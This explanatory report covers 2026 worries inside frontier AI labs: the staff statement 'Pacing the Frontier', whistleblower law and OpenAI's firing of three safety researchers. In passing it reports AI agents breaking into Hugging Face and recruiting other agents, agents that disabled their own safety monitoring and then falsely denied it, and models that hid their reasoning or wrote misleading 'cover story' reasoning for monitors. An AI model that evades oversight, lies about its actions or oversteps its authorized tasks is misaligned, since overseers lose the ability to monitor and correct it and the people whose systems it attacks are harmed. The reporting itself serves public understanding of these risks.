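The investigators' report gives reasons for caution about this. Agents acting as recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, and one researcher thought the sacrifices could be a side effect of that training.

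### Are they just too persistent?

A milder explanation is that companies have trained agents never to give up, and that these agents sometimes push past limits they should respect. In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

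Over-persistence fits the Hugging Face attack well, since most of the agents ran on an extremely persistent model and many had impossible tasks. If over-persistence is the whole explanation, companies might fix much of the problem by giving agents fewer impossible tasks and rewarding them for saying when they can't complete a task. Pachocki reports some progress, describing GPT-6 Astra as "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

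However, customers also set impossible tasks without knowing it, and companies want agents that keep trying when work gets hard. Persistence is also consistent with the insiders' argument, since Pachocki argues that hard training on difficult goals teaches a model to reason its way around good values. If an agent disables its monitoring to finish a job, people still lose that means of oversight. The false denial is harder to explain by persistence, unless the agent lied in order to keep working.

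### Would slow experiments hold AI back?

Code can be tested within seconds, but a large training experiment may run for weeks, and people may disagree about what the result means. The OpenAI researcher accepts that these delays and disagreements limit how much AI can speed up research today, and sees no clear trend yet in how well models design experiments, interpret them or decide when to scale up.

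A research project might take 100 days, 40 for coding and 60 for running experiments and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 64 days, which is about 1.6 times the original speed. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days. A runaway cycle is impossible under these conditions unless AI also speeds up the experiments and decisions.

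The researcher thinks AI might speed up AI research. Models can try many different ideas at small scale, analyze more data than people could, and use advanced mathematics to work on problems in training. A team would then need fewer slow experiments. The researcher also sees most AI research as a well-defined task of improving a few chosen measurements, which is the kind of work that models do best.

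If slow feedback holds AI back, it may hold back safety research even more. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. A team can quickly measure whether a new model solves more problems, but not whether it would behave well if it thought nobody was watching. So even a modest speed-up could widen the gap between what models can do and what people know about them.

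Some outsiders reject the idea of a runaway cycle. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI. Pachocki's argument doesn't strictly depend on superintelligence, because he writes that AI can be very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. That weakens Newport's objection to the general fear of losing control, but not his objection to Christiano's version, which relies on superintelligence arriving soon.

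### Can anyone solve it in time?

Insiders who accept most of this argument still disagree about whether the problem can be solved in time. Pachocki is worried but fairly hopeful. He believes "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. But he thinks researchers can improve how they monitor written reasoning, perhaps by combining it with tools for inspecting activity inside the network. He wants companies to slow down where necessary and to use AI to work on alignment.

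Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. After that, he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has said that his company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

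Kahn calls part of Pachocki's case circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. It isn't circular if AI can become good at alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to trust. The main disagreement is probably over which will happen first. Pachocki thinks people can stay involved and build up evidence of safety one model at a time. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* warns that models may already be close to slanting their advice on alignment to suit their own preferences, and that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take charge of work that models do. If so, slowing down wouldn't be enough.

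The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced a small version of this problem. They had six days on site and roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. So they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

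## How widely are the fears shared across companies, jobs and ranks?

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies, from recruiters to chief scientists, have signed a public statement warning that AI may soon improve faster than people can control it. The statement is the best public evidence of how widely staff share this fear, but the signers are a small part of the workforce. About 4% of people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the end of the first day. The signers also disagree about how bad the situation is.

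### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, AI might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and society "may need the option to buy time". But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. So the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

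The statement doesn't describe these tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that some experts have in mind something like nuclear arms control, where each side accepts limits and can check that the other keeps to them. For AI, that would require rules that bind every lab at once and a way to verify that a rival lab has slowed down. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google who signed the statement, added that antitrust rules make it harder for the companies to coordinate.

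The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) pointed out on the first day. Some coverage missed this, including ABC30's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which reported that the staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". That is too broad, because several signers wrote that they want a slowdown soon.

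The statement's vague wording made it easier to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, complained about the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of models that sometimes break into other companies, while many signers meant machines that could replace humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes his criticism and agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, but thinks that was the right choice.

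### Anthropic's staff were the most likely to sign

Of the 1,134 people on the first-day list, all but 18 worked at four companies.

| Company | First-day signers | Share of signers who withheld their names | Signers who left a comment | Share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | About a quarter | 22 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | About a sixth | 15 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | About a third | 16 | 1.9% |
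| Meta | 62 | About a sixth | 14 | Not known |

The last column comes from a count by Andrew Trask that thezvi reprints. Trask divided the number of signers that evening, which was slightly higher, by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn. Those headcounts are rough. Google's is only about 10,200, which seems to cover Google DeepMind alone, while the signers come from all over Google, including its cloud business, so the true share at Google DeepMind is probably below 1.9%. The headcounts also include sales and office staff, so the share of researchers who signed may well be higher at all three companies.

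Even so, Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, so official approval can't explain all of this. But Dario Amodei signed it, which probably influenced his staff more than a company post would. Sam Altman is not among the named signers on the first-day list, although Axios reported him saying the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. Anthropic may also have hired more people who already had these worries.

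Google's signers were the most likely to withhold their names, perhaps because their employer hadn't endorsed the statement. But Meta's signers don't fit that explanation. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, criticized such ideas on the day the statement appeared, arguing that talk of AI doom and centralized control was itself more dangerous. Yet Meta's chief scientist signed, and most of the other signers there gave their names too. Perhaps the more cautious people at Meta didn't sign.

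thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. The total rose to 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. So about 86% of the people who had signed by then did so on the first day, and the campaign seems to have quickly reached most of those who were ready to sign.

### What 70 signers said they feared

Seventy people on the first-day list of *Pacing the Frontier* signers left comments. The table sorts the comments by the dangers they mention. One comment can count in several rows, and the larger counts are approximate because some comments are vague, such as one that consists only of "Think of all we love".

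| Danger mentioned | Comments | Who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, extinction or another catastrophe | About 20 | Safety researchers, software engineers, a data scientist, an operations manager |
| Competition that pushes companies or countries to go too fast | About 20 | People in nearly every kind of job |
| Cyberattacks | 5 | Four people at Meta, including a vice president, and one at Anthropic |
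| Chemical, biological or similar weapons | 3 | A safety researcher and a project manager at Meta, and one person at Anthropic |
| Concentrated power | 3 | People at OpenAI, Meta and the startup Thinking Machines |
| Disinformation | None | |

The statement is about the pace of AI research, so people who fear disinformation had little reason to mention it. But several commenters listed other dangers that have little to do with pace, such as environmental harm and discrimination, and did not mention disinformation. This fits with how the companies have shifted their attention away from disinformation.

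Only one of the 70, a data engineer at Meta, mentioned the Hugging Face attack, although reporters treated it as the main background to the statement. The others wrote much more about how fast their own work was changing. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that many signers probably acted out of a general unease with many causes.

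Fear of catastrophe was more common among safety staff, but far from limited to them. About half the commenters gave no job title, or only "Member of Technical Staff". Another dozen or so worked in safety, testing or security, judging by their titles or comments, and about half of these mentioned loss of control or catastrophe. About a quarter of all the other commenters did. These groups are small, and some safety researchers surely gave vague titles.

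Some of the bleakest comments came from people who don't work on safety. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid of all paths" that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was "contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Micah Carroll, who does work on misaligned models at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

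Other signers were reluctant. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, warned that slowing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan made in advance would be better than one made in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposes rules that big companies shape to their own advantage. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely.

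The signature count includes both people who fear for humanity's survival and people who want a sensible precaution. The comments suggest that both groups are substantial but can't show their relative size, because only 6% of signers left one and people with strong feelings are probably more likely to write. Meta employees also wrote 14 of the 70 comments, though they make up only 5% of the signers. This affects the row on cyberattacks, since four of the five people who mentioned them work at Meta.

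### Are senior staff more worried?

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has claimed that senior staff are more concerned than their colleagues. The list of signers seems to support his claim. It includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and several of Anthropic's co-founders. thezvi observed that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed.

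But he also thought the effort to collect signatures had concentrated on senior people. That would make sense, because a chief scientist's name attracts more news coverage than an unknown engineer's. Senior staff can also sign more safely, since they are harder to replace and often helped decide the company's position. The pattern could therefore appear even if worry were equally common at every rank. Some of the most senior people, including Altman, Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, are not among the named signers. Hassabis's absence doesn't show a lack of concern, since two weeks earlier he had publicly proposed a US-led body that could slow the industry.

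Google's job titles come closest to showing whether senior employees signed more often than junior ones, because many of them state a rank. Of the roughly 125 Google employees who gave their names, more than 20 are "staff" scientists or engineers, a fairly senior grade, or rank higher. They signed more often than their juniors if such people make up a tenth of the relevant workforce, but less often if they make up a third. Without that figure, the list can't show which is true. Job titles at OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow even this comparison, because a new hire and a team leader may have the same title.

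The research interviews offer a little more support for Marks's claim. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that, when it comes to worries about self-improving AI, the leaders "bring them up on their own". This is better evidence than a signature, because the researcher was anonymous and had no need to flatter anyone. But the researcher described leaders at one company and didn't compare them with the people below them, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

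### Where labs and universities disagree

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 and published the results in March 2026. They spoke to 11 current and former lab researchers, nine academics, and five people from other companies and nonprofits. People at the labs routinely talked about runaway AI self-improvement, while academics treated such talk as risky for their careers.

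The two groups disagreed mainly about how smoothly AI would take over AI research. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path in which today's methods keep improving until models can do the job. Academics more often expected an obstacle that would take a new idea to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those will be.

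The group disagreed less about whether automated AI research would be dangerous. Twenty of the 25 called it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only five did not, so at least four of the nine academics must have agreed. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

The most common concern, raised in 18 interviews, was that faster AI research would make every other danger from AI worse. In 17, people worried that laws, institutions or human understanding would fall behind. Six worried that power would become concentrated, because the first company or country to automate its research might gain a permanent lead. Another six worried that people would lose their jobs or their importance, and one professor expected this to happen to AI researchers.

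Lab researchers weren't unanimous either. One objected to the "all or nothing" picture of self-improvement, in which nothing happens until somebody suddenly gets it working, and thought it was already happening and would continue gradually. Participants who knew Chinese, German or British researchers described them as skeptical too, so the divide may be partly between Silicon Valley and everywhere else. Because there were only 25 participants and they weren't randomly selected, the interviews show what the arguments are much better than they show how many people hold each view.

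### Why do people inside the labs believe it more?

Lab researchers' preferred explanation is that they have better information. One former lab researcher said that people inside had watched AI improve every two years while the arguments that it would stall "just turned out to be false". The lab researchers' expectation that AI would master coding first has also held up well. But 17 of the 25 people in the study expected something similar, and only 11 of the 25 had ever worked at a frontier company, so at least six outsiders made a similar forecast without inside information.

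Selection could produce a gap even if nobody learned anything at work. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 young AI researchers believe that self-improving AI is coming soon, and 30% of these believers take jobs at frontier labs, but only 5% of the others do. The labs then employ 600 believers and 400 others, so 60% of their recruits hold the belief, compared with 20% of the original group. Participants told Field and colleagues that something like this happens, but nobody measured how strong the effect is.

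In a small 2021 survey, views differed widely between organizations that attract different people. A MIRI researcher sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, including staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% overall, 26% among those who said they worked at OpenAI, and 70% among MIRI's staff.

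OpenAI was building some of the world's most capable language models at the time, and MIRI wasn't building any. If inside access were the main source of fear, OpenAI's researchers should have been more worried than MIRI's. It seems more likely that MIRI attracted people who already expected the worst, or that its staff persuaded one another. The groups were tiny, though, with only five respondents from MIRI, and nobody gave DeepMind as an employer. The survey also went only to people who already studied AI risk, so it can't show what OpenAI's other staff thought. Still, some people at OpenAI took the danger seriously more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

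Group culture could widen the gap further. A professor told Field and colleagues that academics treat skepticism as a sign of competence: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". That could keep believers at universities quiet, and leaders' open talk of self-improvement could do the same to doubters at labs. Some of the skeptics also said that labs have a financial motive to exaggerate what their technology will do, because they answer to investors.

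More than one of these explanations could be true. The best way to separate them would be to ask the same people how worried they are before they join a lab, after a year there, and after they leave. If information matters most, newcomers should become more worried as they see the evidence, and should stay worried after they leave. The four former lab researchers in the interviews had mixed views about how clear the path to automated research is. That counts slightly against the information explanation, but four people are too few to rely on, and doubters may be more likely to leave.

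The interviews with professors and students took place nearly a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and before outsiders could use models as capable as those of late 2026. If their doubts came from a lack of information, many should have changed their minds by now. If the doubts came from academic culture, or from the kind of person who stays in academia, the gap should be about the same.

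### What can we learn from people who didn't sign?

The 96% who didn't sign are not all opponents. The later signatures suggest that some hadn't heard of the statement on the first day. Others may have agreed about the danger but distrusted the US government, or thought the request too weak. Some probably don't think about the subject much, because they sell software or design hardware. Some must disagree, as Zuckerberg does.

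Fear of their employer probably also kept some people from signing. Signers could withhold their names from the public, but Huxiu reports that the organizers verified each signer's identity, so even anonymous signers had to trust them with their names. Fear is a less convincing explanation at Anthropic, where about 90% of the staff also hadn't signed by the end of the first day. This suggests that most people who don't sign such statements have more ordinary reasons.

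The signatures therefore give only a minimum for the number of people who want the option to slow AI down. At Anthropic that minimum is about one employee in ten, but the true figure could be 15% or 80% with the same list of signatures. Narrowing that range would take an anonymous poll of a random sample of staff. The poll would have to ask separately about the danger and the remedy, since people like Sawyer support preparing for a slowdown that they doubt would work.

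## What happens when employees raise concerns?

Staff at frontier AI companies usually take a concern to colleagues and managers first, and outsiders rarely learn what happens next. The companies have paused training and held back a model, but in the clearest cases they acted after an incident or a failed test, not after complaints from staff. Employees have some legal protection if they go to a regulator, but very little if they go to an outside evaluator or a journalist. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom says the company objected to how he had communicated with an outside evaluator.

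### From a colleague to the board

Most concerns begin as ordinary disagreements at work, such as a researcher telling a colleague that a test was rushed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who speak up, expects staff to raise most risks inside their company first. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, from mid-2025, cites a US program that pays people for reporting financial misconduct, in which three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to deal with the problem internally.

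If a manager can't or won't act on a concern, employees may take it to executives. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. Constantin (2026) reports this account in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, citing a letter from 20 House Democrats, who took it from The New York Times. The lawmakers added that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings in its reply to an earlier letter from them.

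The next stage is formal review. OpenAI restructured its safety organization in 2025 and put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The board also has a Safety and Security Committee. In October 2026, the three fired researchers wrote to both groups and to a third OpenAI body, the Mission Advisory Council.

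It is hard to tell how well companies' channels for raising concerns work. In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies AIWI looked at that had published its whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after public pressure over its exit agreements. None of the six published how many reports they received or what happened to the people who made them.

Some insiders told AIWI that they didn't understand or trust their company's system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI doesn't say how many people it spoke to, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity probably trust their employers less than most of their colleagues do.

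Public cases also make internal channels look worse than they are, because the press is unlikely to report on a manager who listens to a worried researcher and delays a test by a week.

### What does the law protect?

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The table shows the main protections at each stage but omits many conditions.

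| Who hears the concern | US federal law | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague with no power to investigate | Little | Little | Little |
| A manager, an internal investigator or the board | Covers some reports of lawbreaking | Covers reports of lawbreaking, and safety staff's reports of catastrophic danger | Covers reports of breaches of EU law |
| An outside evaluator | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
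| A regulator | Covers some reports of lawbreaking | Same as for a manager | Covers reports of breaches of EU law |
| A journalist | Very little | Very little | Limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public |

Congress has considered a bill specifically to protect AI whistleblowers. The bill was still a proposal in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called for a stronger version.

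California's SB 53, passed in 2025, bars frontier AI companies from punishing a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a "catastrophic risk", even if the company has broken no law. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Large companies must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell directors about reports at least once a quarter.

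SB 53 also closed a gap that AIWI had pointed out. Until then, an employee who reported that a company was breaking its own safety policy generally had no legal protection, because such policies were voluntary. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so violating the framework is now illegal.

The law's weak point is its definition of "covered employee", which includes only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) strongly criticizes the law in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, partly because late amendments narrowed eligibility.

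A safety researcher in San Francisco may have good reason to believe that her company's next model could escape its control and cause a catastrophe. Federal law gives her little protection, because training the model isn't a crime. California's SB 53 protects her if she tells her manager or the state's attorney general, but not if she tells a reporter. SB 53 may not cover an engineer who trains the model and has the same fear. The state's general whistleblower law would protect him if he reported a suspected breach of the law, but not if he reported only a danger. Yet people outside safety teams left some of the bleakest comments on *Pacing the Frontier*.

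EU law has stronger requirements for reporting channels. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal one and must normally respond to a report within three months. If an employer punishes someone who made a protected report, the employer must show it had another reason. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But most staff of these companies work in the United States, and EU law probably gives them little protection. AIWI said it had "good reason to believe" that several companies' policies violated the EU rules, but it offered the details only in private messages, so readers can't check the claim.

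Even under a good law, an employer's motives are hard to prove. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to these objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. They treat the case as part of a pattern, but outsiders can't rule out OpenAI's explanation either.

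### What staff did in 2024

In March 2024 the consulting company Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department based on conversations with more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes what some of the staff said in private. One thought their lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another worried that their lab couldn't contain artificial general intelligence, even though it expected to build it soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab's practices thought the lab was adjusting its models to pass safety tests.

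Many technical staff also thought their company's security couldn't stop a skilled attacker from stealing its models. The intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic that Christiano described in November 2026 are fairly good evidence that they were right. The other complaints are harder to assess because Gladstone didn't name the speakers or their companies. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, called the project a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers' concerns, so it presumably attracted the most worried researchers.

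Harris also explained why these people hadn't gone public. Many believed they would lose their influence over important decisions if they did. Staying quiet for that reason is reasonable for someone who can still change a manager's mind, but it can go on for years if the chance to do so always seems close.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. According to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, he put about $2 million at risk, 85% of his family's net worth.

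OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It is unclear how many people the agreements had silenced. AIWI repeats an estimate from a forum post that they had bound more than 500 former employees, with only five publicly confirmed as released. Others may have been released too, since they would have no particular reason to announce it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reported that they listed dangers ranging from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to misinformation and a loss of control that could end in human extinction. But their argument was mostly about accountability. They wrote that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies "accountable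 to the public", but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking.

The signers of the 2024 letter asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of their handling of risks.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- Companies would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
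- Companies would not punish staff who shared confidential information about risks publicly after other channels had failed.

SB 53 now requires large companies to follow something like the second principle, though only for covered employees and without the independent organization. AIWI thinks Kokotajlo's case influenced the law but concedes that nobody knows of a direct link. There has been the least progress on the fourth principle.

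### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the nonprofits OpenAI invited to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

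OpenAI has given only a general reason for the firings. It first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations, but it didn't connect the firings to METR or to the break-in, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). On October 9 it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

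Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave three different explanations in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their four-page letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They gave more details in posts on X.

| Researcher | What the researcher says OpenAI objected to, or was working on | The researcher's defense |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR (he says OpenAI told him this aloud, not in writing) | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation |
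| Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | Work with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor | Senior people supported the work, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |

They also denied leaking information about the design of OpenAI's Astra models to The Information, a technology news site. They wrote that they had no reason to leak it because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Balesni said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

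The House Democrats added that OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the break-in. Constantin reports that the researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

Many people use disappearing messages routinely, so using them doesn't show that anybody leaked anything. But a company trying to find out what its staff told an outsider has a fair reason to dislike them, because they destroy the evidence. The researchers' letter doesn't mention the chats, which leaves a gap in their account.

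OpenAI's account has a bigger gap. The company called its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that people were making up the policies for this unprecedented investigation as they went along. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the rules that applied in August, which would not require revealing what the three said or did.

Both sides may be partly right if OpenAI found real violations that it would have overlooked in an employee who caused it less trouble. Wang's explanation doesn't involve outside evaluators, so it doesn't fit well with the theory that OpenAI was punishing people for talking to METR. But if her account is complete, accidentally opening an email would be a strangely minor reason to fire someone.

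In a similar case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said the company had objected to a document he shared with outside researchers for feedback. thezvi warned in *OpenAI #8* that the details came from Aschenbrenner's own account.

Whistleblower law fits the 2026 case badly. The three say they were doing work they thought OpenAI had approved, not reporting wrongdoing, although the lawmakers called them "apparent whistleblowers". SB 53 doesn't mention outside evaluators, so it may not protect even a covered employee who talks to one.

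Korbak and colleagues worried most about the effect of the firings on people who stayed at OpenAI. They wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is", and that communications about the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. There is no public evidence of how many people became more cautious.

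They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR, but this didn't happen. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements that let METR and three other organizations study its models from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI, 2026). The evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

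An evaluator can pass on an employee's concern only if it has access to the relevant evidence. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI in September why it had given METR and Redwood data from only a limited period. It also asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the evaluators' requests and whether they had seen complete logs of the break-in.

### Going to Congress and the press

Elected officials can publicly ask a company to explain a firing, though they can't order it to rehire someone. The 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions about the firings and recent security incidents, and asked for answers by November 13. They also wanted Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information.

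Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have had more influence. In September 2026, two Republican senators and a Democrat were negotiating an AI safety bill. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that Coxon's departure had largely motivated the bill, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. His resignation had reached an enormous audience, and recent cyberattacks had already made lawmakers nervous, so a resignation in a quieter month may not have the same effect.

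Many insiders talk to journalists without giving their names. AIWI found 16 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, six of them at OpenAI and five at xAI. In one, insiders reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. AIWI concluded that anonymous disclosure now far outpaces named disclosure. However, it selected these cases from more than 70, included some that had little to do with dangerous AI, and didn't ask the companies for their side.

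Anonymity can also fail. In February 2026, according to AIWI's summary of press reports, OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. It could search staff messages, email and documents to work out who had seen information that later appeared in the news. Having seen the information doesn't show that someone gave it to a reporter, so a system like this could also bring suspicion on employees who said nothing.

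In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Mills of Axios about a dispute over what Anthropic and OpenAI should do with their strongest models. They said the unreleased models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release them. Some of the models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote misleading "cover story" reasoning for the people monitoring them.

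Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem. Some wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, perhaps giving outsiders access only through specific products for science or business. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Keeping a model internal would stop criminals from using it but, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, wouldn't protect anyone from the model itself. Stopping training would deal with both dangers, but it would hurt the company much more, and rivals might keep training their own models.

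Employees at more than one company told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the concerns more directly, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts during training, and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

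Neither reply contradicts the employees' main claim. Both companies also had reason to be agreeable, since they were already telling the public they took these risks seriously. The account fits what Pachocki had said about written reasoning becoming less reliable, but outsiders can't test claims about models they can't use. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra earlier that month, so the doubts evidently hadn't stopped every release.

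### When the companies slowed down

Several times in 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic did something that worried employees had been asking for. Usually there was also another reason.

| What the company did | What came before it | Role of staff pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI backed down on its exit agreements (2024) | Kokotajlo's refusal and press coverage | Strong |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks (August 2026) | The Hugging Face break-in and *Pacing the Frontier* | Unclear |
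| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Poor results in alignment tests | No sign of it |
| OpenAI paused work on its most capable models (September 20 to October 1, 2026) | A research model gained limited internet access | No sign of it |
| Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks (November 2026) | No incident, according to Dario Amodei | Unclear |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company acting on a test. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards on alignment. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving the earlier one left it without a new flagship to sell for about a month, a real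 but limited sacrifice.

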